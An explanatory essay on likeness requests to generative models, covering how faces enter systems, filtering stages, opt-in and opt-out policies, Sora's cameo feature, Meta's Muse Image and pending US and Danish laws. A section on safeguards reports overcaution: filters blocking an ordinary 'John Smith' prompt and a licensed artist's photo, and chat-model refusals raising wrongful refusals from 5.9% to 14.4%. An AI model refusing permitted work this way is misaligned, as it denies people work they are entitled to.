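# How generative models should treat requests for real people's likenesses

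## What a likeness request is, and where a model's policy acts

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. Many of those instructions involve real people, such as a senator drawn as a cartoon, a friend's face on a film poster, or a dead father's voice reading a letter. A likeness is the set of features by which others recognise a particular person, chiefly face, body, voice and manner of speech. A likeness request is a request for a model to produce or alter content that shows, voices or imitates an identifiable real person. The usual term in US bills and statutes for a result realistic enough to pass for a recording is "digital replica", so the cartoon senator is a likeness but not a digital replica.

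The model's operator must decide which of these requests to fulfil. It can block a likeness until the person agrees (an opt-in policy) or allow it until the person objects (an opt-out policy). It can also apply a category rule, based on what kind of person the content depicts, or a use-based rule, based on what the content shows or does. All of these require some information about the person, and how much the system has depends first on how the likeness enters the system.

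### Four routes to a likeness

The oldest way to request a person's likeness is by name. Image models train on captioned pictures, and if enough captions attach one name to one face, the name alone will produce that face. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) put the threshold at roughly 200 to 600 training images, depending on the model and whether the target was a face or an art style.

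When a model hasn't learned what a named person looks like, it makes up a face. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested four image models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the obscure, and on a similar made-up name for each ("Jolie Fuster" for "Jodie Foster"). They generated four images per name on each model and used face-recognition software to compare the images with a real photograph and with one another. The models drew much the same face each time for a name they had learned, but assorted faces for an unfamiliar one, based on whatever the name suggested about the person's background. Fame predicted resemblance only moderately (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53), and results varied by model: the two Stable Diffusion models reproduced the performer Casey Wilson's face, while the two Flux models drew strangers. So a private person's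 name will usually produce a stranger, but you can't tell from fame alone which faces a given model has learned. People can also share a name; "Michael Jordan", for example, is both a basketball player and a machine-learning researcher.

With an uploaded photo, a model can depict someone who isn't famous, because the photo shows it the person's face. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, note that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent, which lets a user place one real person in a series of invented scenes. Voice cloning systems similarly extract a speaker's characteristics from a recording and apply them to new words. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, reminds users to hold the necessary rights to whatever they upload. It also says that the model's image search, which fetches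 reference pictures from the web during generation, cannot search for people. Without that exclusion, a user could give only a person's name, and the model could use a few public photos of that person instead of an upload.

The third route is a small add-on file, trained on someone's pictures, that a user loads into an existing model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's layers consist largely of matrices of numbers, called weights. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that an input z yields W₀z + BAz. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 20 images, 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory can be enough to make a LoRA.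 The paper found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on the sharing site Civitai. Of the 2,000 it analyzed more closely, 96% targeted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with under 10,000 followers.

Sites that host add-ons often cannot tell whom an add-on depicts. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that moderators rely heavily on the uploader's own description, tags and sample images, which may be incomplete or false. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of the Civitai models and add-ons it studied, or 15.27%, carried a tag for replicating a real individual, but a count based on tags will miss any whose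 uploader hid the subject.

Text is the fourth route, and it needs no picture. A language model trained on someone's speeches, interviews and posts can write in that person's manner, and a user can paste in samples from anyone less well documented. The output contains no face or voice for software to match. A name, a turn of phrase or the context identifies the person, at least until someone uses a cloned voice to read the text aloud.

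### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user uploads a snapshot of a friend, Dana, and types, "Show Dana shaking hands with the finance minister at a party." The request identifies a private person by photo and a public figure by office. A public figure is someone well known enough that the public has an interest in discussing them. On a hosted service, the request typically passes through five points of control, though companies arrange them differently.

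**The prompt check.** According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens the request before it goes to the image generator, and a second safety model then examines the text and any uploaded image. These inputs may be enough to identify "the finance minister" but not "Dana", and they don't show whether Dana has given permission. Google Cloud's image generation documentation lists "Celebrity" and "Child" among the categories it filters in both prompts and outputs, but no category for consent.

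Two developers' forum posts suggest how this goes wrong. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, one developer reports that Google's system blocked a prompt for a close-up of "John Smith" in a sharp suit and returned the code that Google lists for celebrities. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost reports having an artist's signed licence for AI-generated video, but the filter rejected the artist's photo before generation began. These are single users' accounts, but they are what one would expect from a filter built to detect fame. Such a filter can't tell from a name alone which person is meant, or from a photo whether its subject has granted a licence.

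In a chat product, the language model that talks to the user also controls what reaches the image generator. It has the whole conversation, including any purpose the user has stated, true or not. It can accept, refuse or rewrite the request. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers explains that the language model revises prompts automatically. For example, it expands a one-line request for a cat hugging an otter into a short paragraph with a mood and a style. Rewriting can also enforce policy. Microsoft describes default rewriting for the older DALL·E 3 generator that steers prompts away from public figures, so a user who asked for a particular minister might receive an image of an anonymous man in a suit instead of a refusal.

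Separate limits apply to what this model may conclude from a face. Anthropic's *Vision* guide states that Claude, which analyses images but does not generate them, refuses to name people in pictures, receives no image metadata and cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. An assistant with those limits cannot establish who Dana is, when the photo was taken, or whether the image is a photo. Models may also be restricted from identifying voices. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' documents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly declined to identify speakers in 98% of test cases, up from 83% in an early version. These restrictions protect privacy, but an assistant that will not identify Dana cannot discover that Dana has objected unless another component does the matching.

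Refusals at this stage also block requests that the policy allows. OpenAI (2025) replayed thousands of adversarial conversations from testers against its GPT-4o image generator, first with only the filters on prompts and outputs, then with the chat model's refusals added. Wrongful compliance, where the system fulfils a request that its policy forbids, fell from 4.5% to 2.9%. Wrongful refusal, where it declines a request that its policy allows, rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. The test covered all of OpenAI's image policies and used deliberately hard prompts, so these rates do not describe everyday use. Even so, adding the refusals was a poor trade unless the extra harm they prevented was serious.

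The **generator** is the image or video model that turns the final prompt and any reference pictures into content. Its weights may contain thousands of faces, but no record of who agreed to what. It can also produce a known face without being given a name, and a policy that screens only prompts will miss these cases. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom no one had requested by name, so it added, among other measures, a classifier that removed such images after generation.

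**The output check** is the first that can inspect a finished picture. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), graders judged that 685 of 3,112 images generated from adversarial prompts in the standard mode broke policy. The prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of those, the image check alone 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 images. None of these figures is specific to likenesses. The later card for Images 2.5 puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in an "Other" category with religious satire and jailbreak attempts.

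OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video and audio generator, comes closer. It reports that, for adult sexual content using a person's likeness, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of the forbidden outputs and allowed 97.6% of the acceptable ones. Those safeguards scan video frames and transcripts of the audio. Because a transcript records only the words, it can expose a fraudulent script but not an unauthorised voice. And no inspection of the handshake picture can show whether the user means to post it as a joke or send it to a newspaper.

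**Account-level controls** use facts from outside the request and are the natural place to handle consent. Google Cloud documents an allowlist that lets approved projects use its Veo video model to depict prominent people whom the filter otherwise rejects. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, it blocked depictions of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which tied the permission to the person's own account. OpenAI also took user reports and penalised violators, conceding that some misuse depends on context that its automatic safeguards lack.

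All of this assumes the company runs the model. Hawkins and colleagues observe that anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine without its filters or its developer's oversight. Of the five controls, only what the developer trained into the weights remains, and an add-on can alter that too.

### Whose interests, and which laws

A likeness can harm the depicted person's privacy, dignity, reputation or income. Privacy is the interest in controlling one's personal information, including one's face. According to Wu and colleagues, Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded in June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. Dignity is the interest in not being degraded or turned into an object for other people's purposes, and a picture can harm it even if no one else sees the picture. Reputation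 depends on what others believe about the person. The person can lose income when a copy replaces paid work or an endorsement.

Two further interests belong to people other than the subject. Viewers have an interest in not being deceived, and they can be deceived even when the subject gives permission. A minister, for example, may approve a fake video of a crowd cheering him. Labelling an image "AI-generated" may protect viewers but do nothing for someone the image humiliates. Users and audiences also have an interest in commenting on, mocking, teaching about and remembering real people, and giving the subject a veto can block this.

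The law protects these interests unevenly. The right of publicity is the right to control commercial use of one's name, image, voice and other recognisable traits. In the US it exists under state law, and *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a study that found 35 states recognising it as of 2020. The right grew out of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 flour posters, and after a backlash the state passed a statute the next year. In 1953 a federal appeals court recognised baseball players' right to license their photographs, which made the interest something a person could sell. The right can cover imitation as well as copying. In 1988 another appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler over a car advertisement that used a soundalike.

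Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to others, that damages someone's reputation. A realistic fake picture can be such a statement even without text. Non-consensual intimate imagery is nude or sexual material, recorded or synthetic, that shows an identifiable person and is made or shared without that person's agreement. Such imagery does harm even if nobody believes it is real, so a disclaimer does not prevent the harm.

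### Seven test requests

The following requests set these interests against one another in different proportions.

1. **The sleeping prime minister.** A user asks for a cartoon of a serving prime minister asleep in parliament. The subject is as public as anyone can be, the drawing will fool nobody, and the prime minister would probably say no.
2. **The King speech.** A teacher wants a realistic video of Martin Luther King Jr. giving a new speech for a school lesson. King died in 1968, so only his estate (the heirs or company holding any rights in his likeness) could agree, and the words would not be his.
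3. **The colleague in swimwear.** A user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks to see the same person in swimwear. There is no nudity, and the system has no sign of the colleague's view.
4. **The grandmother.** A user uploads an old photo of their dead grandmother and asks the model to restore and animate it. The system cannot confirm the relationship.
5. **The two athletes.** One request names a male athlete and asks for him shirtless; another names a female athlete and asks for the same pose. This is meant as a paired test, two requests alike in every respect but one, although people will disagree about what equivalent clothing would be.
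6. **The young singer.** A promoter wants a 16-year-old singer on a concert poster. She is famous and a minor, and the use is commercial and quite ordinary.
7. **The billionaire's monologue.** A user asks for a satirical monologue in a living billionaire's voice. That could mean a page of text in his manner or an audio file that sounds like him, and the jokes might be identical in both.

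## Consent as the rule

Under an opt-in policy, Dana and the finance minister would each have to agree before the model made the party picture. A large part of the policy's appeal is that the operator doesn't have to decide whether a town councillor, or someone with 9,000 followers, is a public figure.

Opt-in also lets the person affected judge what is acceptable, which varies from person to person. A recovering alcoholic may hate a picture of himself holding a beer, which most people would find harmless. No operator's list of harmful uses will include that picture, because the operator doesn't know his history.

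Finally, requiring consent makes whoever wants the picture responsible for getting permission. Otherwise the subjects have to search for depictions of themselves and complain. Even well-funded organisations struggle with that, and a private person without a lawyer would do worse. In October 2025 Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, national executive director of the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA, argued that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material (Michigan Public, 2025).

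### Would object, or has agreed?

The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter gives this position a moral basis in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021). She argues that deepfakes are not inherently wrong, but can be depending on whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Deceit and bad intentions can occur in any medium, but she considers deepfakes distinctive because they use someone's image or voice to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to be portrayed. In her view, face and voice are so close to a person's identity that protection against this should be a fundamental moral right.

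Whether a person would object to a picture is a different question from whether they have agreed to it, and the answers can conflict. Dana might be delighted by the handshake picture, but an opt-in model would refuse this harmless request if nobody had asked Dana. Or Dana might have agreed to appear in friends' pictures but be appalled by this one. Then the model would wrong Dana despite having valid permission.

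An alternative to asking the person is to have the model estimate what they would say. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning about social contracts in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. David Enoch is more sympathetic in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He separates two things people value in autonomy: having the final say over their own affairs, and living in line with their deepest commitments. Only actual consent respects a person's final say, but hypothetical consent can matter to their commitments. This helps explain why a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have wanted the operation.

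These arguments mostly favour asking people for consent to use their likeness over guessing whether they would give it. A living person can usually answer, the picture is rarely urgent, and the guess would come from a user who wants the picture or a company that profits from making it. Guessing is easier to justify when the person can't be asked, as with the dead.

It may also matter whether anyone else sees the result. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), argue that distributing a pornographic deepfake without consent violates a person's right not to have others tamper with their social identity. They think that making one and keeping it private is worrisome but perhaps not inherently wrong. If they are right, a model that requires consent before it generates anything will sometimes be stricter than it morally needs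 to be. The operator still has a reason to be strict, since it loses control of the file once the user downloads it.

### What a valid yes contains

Dana's consent must be given freely, and by Dana rather than by someone with Dana's photo or password. Dana has to know what the system can do, how realistic the results are and who might see them. The permission also needs a scope, such as "my friends may put me in holiday scenes", because "you may use my face" allows almost anything. It needs an end date, because nobody at 20 can foresee what models will do with their face when they are 40. Dana must also be able to withdraw it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

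A model can't determine from a prompt whether most of these conditions are met, but it can consult a record of who may use a person's face, for what purposes and until when. A consent registry is a database of such records, and it may include objections as well as permissions. OpenAI's Sora app contained something close to one.

### Sora's cameo feature

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published at the app's launch, set the goal of giving users end-to-end control of their likeness.

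To create a cameo, Dana would have recorded a short video with sound, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. OpenAI recommended a well-lit room and a range of facial expressions. Sora turned the recording into a reusable digital version of Dana, who then chose which users could put it in their videos. The options ranged from Dana alone to everyone on the app, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose for his own cameo. If a friend used Dana's cameo, Dana could see the resulting video, even an unpublished draft, and could delete or report it. Dana could also revoke the friend's access at any time.

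Users could also set preferences for how their likeness appeared, such as always wearing a fedora, OpenAI's example at launch. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn on a stricter mode that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Nobody could download a draft containing another person's likeness, and published videos containing one carried a watermark. By then the feature was called "characters". OpenAI had extended it to pets and objects within weeks of the launch, just after the celebrity-video company Cameo sued over the original name, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*.

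Sora did well on identity and withdrawal. A fresh recording is much better evidence that the owner of the face is present than a ticked box. It did less well on scope. Dana would see a draft only after the friend had made and watched it, so this was notice rather than approval. Anyone who opened their likeness to everyone had agreed to appear in videos nobody had thought of yet. Neither of OpenAI's two descriptions mentions an expiry date, so a permission presumably lasted until the person revoked it.

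People who had never signed up had less reliable protection. Soon after the launch, the actor Bryan Cranston told SAG-AFTRA that Sora was producing his voice and likeness without his consent or any payment. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quoted him as "deeply concerned not just for myself, but for all performers". On October 20, 2025, Cranston, the union, OpenAI, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement, reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). According to the statement, OpenAI's policy had required opt-in from the start. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and strengthened its guardrails.

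So the signatories themselves thought the policy was right and the enforcement failed. Such failures can be expected because a system can admit registered people by matching them to a record, but to block everyone else it has to recognize that a video shows a real person for whom it has no record. OpenAI responded by blocking "public figures" who had not used the feature, which made fame matter again. A name filter is not enough either, since DALL·E 3 had drawn famous faces without being asked to.

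For private people, the consent rule is weakest when users upload photos. By March 2026, Sora accepted photos of family and friends if the user declared that those people had agreed, without requiring a recording from them. People who had died could not provide a recording.

OpenAI closed the Sora product on April 26, 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* advised users to export their content and promised to delete their data permanently after any final export window. Deleting stored faces and voices is good for privacy. But a permission registry that belongs to one app ends with the app, so Sora's permission settings are presumably deleted too, while exported videos survive without them.

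### Consent as a legal right

Sora's rules were one company's choice, but pending bills in the US and Denmark would make consent to realistic imitations a legal right.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), which the Judiciary Committee approved in June, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Donaldson (2026), summarising the bill for the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this a new federal intellectual property right. Owners can normally sell intellectual property outright, but under this bill a living person could only license the right, not transfer it, even through bankruptcy or a court order.

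The licensing limits resemble the conditions for valid consent. An adult's licence could last no more than ten years and would need the person's own signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The bill as introduced also let a representative sign for a living adult, but the committee's version removes that option. A licence for someone under 18 would need court approval, could last no more than five years, and would end when the person turned 18. The main omission is a right to withdraw by cancelling a licence early. A work made under a licence could also stay in use after the licence ended.

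A violator would owe either a fixed sum or the victim's actual damages plus any further profits from the violation, whichever was greater.

| Violator | For each work containing an unauthorised replica | For each product built to make unauthorised replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Online service that tried in good faith to meet its duties, such as removing reported material | $25,000 | $25,000 |
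| Online service that did not try | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

Defendants would generally be liable only if they knew of the violation or wilfully avoided knowing. Services that host other people's material could also be liable after receiving a proper notice. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Labelling the replica as AI-made would be no defence, which fits the idea that using a person's likeness without consent is wrong even when no one is deceived.

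However, the bill would not require providers of general-purpose models to follow an opt-in policy. It penalises making a replica available to the public, and offering a product designed or marketed to replicate specific people without authorisation. Such products could include an add-on built to reproduce one actress, but not an ordinary image generator, whose provider the bill protects from liability merely for supplying it. Fame can still matter under the bill. Someone who publishes a replica that resembles a real person purely by coincidence escapes liability only if that person has no public recognition or the likeness has no commercial value.

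Denmark would put its consent rule in the Copyright Act. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the draft prohibits publishing a realistic digital imitation of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent, and it gives performers separate protection for their performances. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the protection would last for 50 years after death and that people could use the EU's Digital Services Act to have platforms remove illegal imitations.

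The draft named July 1, 2026 as its starting date, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on October 8. She hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone turned a photo from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it deeply intrusive even if its maker meant it as satire. Her bill might not have stopped that video. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill allows satire, parody and political criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation.

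Copyright is an unusual basis for a right to refuse. A parliamentary question recorded by the Folketinget (2025), Denmark's parliament, cites criticism by the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz and notes an apparent paradox: copyright traditionally supports the sharing of creative work through licences and payment, whereas this proposal is meant to prevent sharing. The concern also applies to NO FAKES. Once people can license their faces, employers and producers have a standard way to ask for those rights.

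Both bills regulate publication. An opt-in policy applies earlier, when the model generates the content, so it would block pictures that neither bill would forbid, such as an animated portrait that never leaves the user's phone.

### When a yes is not enough

An actor whose next job depends on a body scan may sign a consent form unwillingly, as may a shop worker whose employer wants an avatar of her for training videos. A registry would show valid consent whether or not they signed willingly. California addressed part of this problem with AB 2602, which its governor signed in September 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA. The law voids a contract term that lets a digital replica replace work the performer would have done in person, if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

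NO FAKES goes further in one respect, since its time limit applies even to people with good lawyers. But it waives all its licence conditions, including those for minors, where a union agreement covers digital replicas. That is reasonable if the union bargains well, because a union can refuse terms that a single actor can't. The shop worker may have no union, and a clear description of the avatar does not help her if she would lose her job by refusing. An operator can't ensure that her agreement is freely given, but it could reduce the damage by letting an employer's permission cover only the named job and expire when the employment ends.

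Scope poses a different problem because people don't read terms. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people sign up for a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed this. People would probably read a detailed likeness licence no more carefully. The operator would learn more about what a person accepts by offering a few concrete choices (friends or strangers, advertising, politics, romance), provided the default is cautious. Users had to turn on Sora's stricter mode, so anyone who never opened the settings got the looser one. Requiring a person's approval of every video before release would be stronger still. A film star with an agent could manage that, but Dana, with dozens of friends on the app, might soon approve everything without looking.

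Withdrawing consent stops new content much more easily than it removes old content. Sora let people delete videos inside the app, but not copies that someone had filmed off a screen. NO FAKES lets licensed works stay in use in some cases, which makes commercial sense because few studios would finance a film if an actor could remove his replica after the premiere. Legal removal can also be limited by country. Kulturministeriet, Denmark's culture ministry, acknowledged that content taken down in Denmark could remain visible on the same platform from other countries. Dana should therefore be able to read on the consent screen, before the recording starts, that revoking permission mainly prevents future use.

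A group picture is more likely to include someone who refuses, and that refusal affects more people. Suppose a user wants to animate a photo of ten wedding guests, and each guest independently has a 90% chance of having agreed. The chance that all ten have agreed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one guest refuses, the nine who wanted the picture can't have it either. A majority vote wouldn't solve this, because other people can't give consent for you. The model could often leave out the person who refused, or substitute an invented face, and animate the rest. This works for a guest in the back row but not for the groom, whom everyone will recognise from his place beside the bride.

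### The test requests under opt-in

An opt-in rule works best in the case of the colleague in swimwear. The colleague hasn't agreed, so the model refuses, and nobody has to decide whether swimwear is sexual. The rule also treats the two athletes equally, since neither appears shirtless without permission. The model can make the young singer's poster if a registry records her permission and someone has checked that she and her guardian gave it. If the promoter's contract exists only on paper, the model will refuse a use that everyone involved has approved, much as Google's filter reportedly rejected a licensed artist's photo.

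Opt-in fits the sleeping prime minister much less well because, applied literally, it lets the head of a government veto the kind of cartoon that newspapers print without asking. It also lets the billionaire veto the written version of the monologue. Operators could confine the rule to digital replicas, as both bills do. The cartoon and the written monologue would then be allowed, and only the audio would need the billionaire's permission. But a picture of the colleague in swimwear would also be allowed if it was obviously a drawing, and the colleague might find it just as degrading as a realistic one. Realistic satire would still need its target's consent.

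In the two remaining requests, the person depicted can no longer consent. King's estate could approve the school video, but his heirs' approval would not establish that he would have agreed. The grandmother may have no formal estate to ask, and a strict opt-in rule would forbid animating her photo even if the whole family wanted it.

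## Allowing a likeness until the person objects

An opt-out policy would let the model animate the grandmother's photo, because nobody has objected. It would also let a user draw the sleeping prime minister without first asking the prime minister's office for permission.

OpenAI adopted this policy for public figures in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator. The company had tried to stop its older DALL·E models from drawing public figures. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new generator would draw any adult public figure who had not opted out. It would still refuse erotic or hateful pictures of them, and photorealistic pictures of famous minors, so OpenAI combined the opt-out policy with rules based on use and age.

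### Jang's argument

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wanted one policy for everyone, regardless of status. Blocking public figures requires someone at the company to decide who is "important enough" to count as one, and she didn't think lab employees should make that decision. An opt-out list lets anyone the model can depict decide for themselves whether to allow it.

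This is a good argument against rules based on fame, but an opt-in policy also spares the company that decision. Jang's case for opt-out in particular depends on what people lose when a model refuses. She describes colleagues asking whether better memes are worth having if people could use them to hurt someone. In her view, that question requires people to justify small moments of humour and connection against a hypothetical worst case. She also thinks people rarely consider the harm of inaction, such as the ideas and jokes that never appear because a company feared misuse.

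The usual safety statistics don't measure this drawback. OpenAI reported that, on prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the new generator wrongly refused only 0.7% of acceptable requests with all its safeguards on. But that figure excludes refusals the policy requires, so under a total ban on public figures, a model could refuse every request for a birthday card with a footballer on it and still have a wrongful-refusal rate of zero.

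Jang doesn't estimate the size of the lost benefits, and harms go uncounted too. Someone whose classmates share a humiliating picture in a private chat may never find out, and so never complain. She also argues that a company should start permissively and revise its policy as it learns. That makes sense for mistakes the company can reverse, but it can't recall a picture users have already downloaded.

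OpenAI didn't apply her reasoning everywhere. The same generator refused to imitate any living artist's style, even if the artist hadn't objected, so a famous painter's style had more protection than the painter's face. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also forbade users to edit pictures of any real person without their explicit consent. The opt-out therefore applied to public figures whom users requested by name, while uploaded photos required opt-in consent, at least in the written policy.

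### How an opt-out list works

**Who may opt out.** Jang offered the opt-out list to anyone the model could depict, whereas OpenAI's policy page offered its form to "public figures". The difference matters to a local broadcaster or a minor athlete, who would have to try their own name on every new model to find out whether it had learned their face. Representatives can also act for a client. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reports that some talent agencies sent opt-out notices for Sora, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also let estates make requests.

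OpenAI's policy page links to the form for objecting but doesn't explain how the company checks the sender's identity. If the check is weak, a prankster could remove a politician from the generator. But a strict check means that people who object must send a passport or face scan to a company they want nothing to do with.

The simplest way for an operator to honor an objection is to block the person's name, but that also blocks namesakes and misses any picture generated from a photo. Matching faces in the finished picture works better, but the operator then has to store a face template for everyone who objected. False matches also become more likely as the list grows. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, and n people are on the list, the chance that a picture of someone not on the list matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent.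 With f at one in a million and 10,000 people listed, that is about 1%. With a million people listed, it is 63%, and the generator would be close to useless for drawing anyone. A face-matching list can therefore protect a few thousand celebrities much more easily than the general public.

A new entry on the list affects only future requests, not existing pictures. Many people will learn that a system can depict them by seeing a picture it has already made, and adding their names to the list then will not undo that picture.

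### Muse Image

Meta tested opt-out on ordinary users. On July 7, 2026, it launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant, and let users add a person to a picture by tagging that person's public Instagram account. Digit quoted Meta's original pitch, since deleted, that the assistant would "use public photos to build a visual that's ready to post". If Dana had a public account, a user could now add Dana to a picture with just the username instead of a photo.

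Meta included every adult's public account by default and excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* reports that Meta told users it would not notify them about content made from their accounts. To opt out, users had to turn off separate switches for posts and reels (Instagram's short videos) in the "Sharing and reuse" menu. TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026) adds that opting out prevented new images but did not delete existing ones. Kanchwala's *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool* (2026) reports that some users said the switch turned back on by itself.

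Meta had a reasonable defence. These adults had chosen to make their accounts public, and they could opt out without going private. Because they were already logged in, they didn't need to prove their identity, which makes Meta's switch easier to use than OpenAI's form. Meta also told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*).

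SAG-AFTRA nevertheless urged all Instagram users to opt out. It called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents many film stars, demanded "clear, documented consent" before any third party used a person's likeness (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). CAA also wanted artists to be able to set terms and monitor use. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy.

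Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered Meta's defence by pointing out that people who posted public photos years ago could not have expected an image generator to use them (Ticong, 2026, *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*). Someone who made an account public in 2016 agreed to let strangers look at the photos and perhaps share them, but it is hard to argue that they agreed to appear in scenes that never happened. Public accounts also contain pictures of other people. Ticong notes that Meta did not explain what the tool would do with a child in an adult's post. Even an adult bystander in someone else's photo cannot opt out, because only the person who posted it controls the setting.

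On July 10 Meta withdrew the tagging feature but kept Muse Image itself. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over how their public content was used, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Clara Fulks, who founded a digital literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow (*Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*) that users still had to opt out of other reuse of their content and that Meta had not removed the pictures already made. Straight Arrow also mentions a report that India's government planned to examine the tool under its deepfake rules, so public anger may not have been the only pressure on Meta.

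The episode is good evidence that organised groups will fight an opt-out policy that covers ordinary people, but much weaker evidence of what most account holders wanted. Meta did not disclose how many pictures users had made with the feature or how many accounts they had drawn on (PPC Land, 2026).

### What silence tells an operator

Shortly after OpenAI's launch, UTS (2025), an Australian university, remarked that the country's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. An operator can't tell from its opt-out list whether a minister's staff read the policy and did nothing, which is arguably acceptance, or whether the minister has never heard of the generator and so hasn't accepted anything.

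The philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976). In his example, the chairman of a board meeting announces a change of schedule and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed, because they all knew he was asking, had time to answer, and could object easily and without serious consequences. Anyone who missed the news about Muse Image did not know they were being asked, so the first condition was not met. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* describes a woman who did not know the tool was using her face until a colleague told her.

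Even when people know about a choice, the default strongly affects the outcome. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. When people had to tick a box to say yes, 48% agreed, compared with 96% who stayed in when they had to tick a box to say no. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change, though it varied a lot between studies. People may stay with a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they treat it as what they already have.

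An operator may learn little from a person's silence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of account holders would object if asked, 30% of all account holders know about the feature, and half of the objectors who know about it opt out. Then only 9% of account holders opt out (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5). The 91% who remain include 51 percentage points who would object, or 56% of the silent group. That is close to the 60% the operator should have expected before checking who had opted out, so a person's silence is almost no evidence of whether they object. If everyone knew about the feature and nine in ten objectors opted out, objectors would make up only 13% of the silent group, and silence would be decent evidence that a person did not object.

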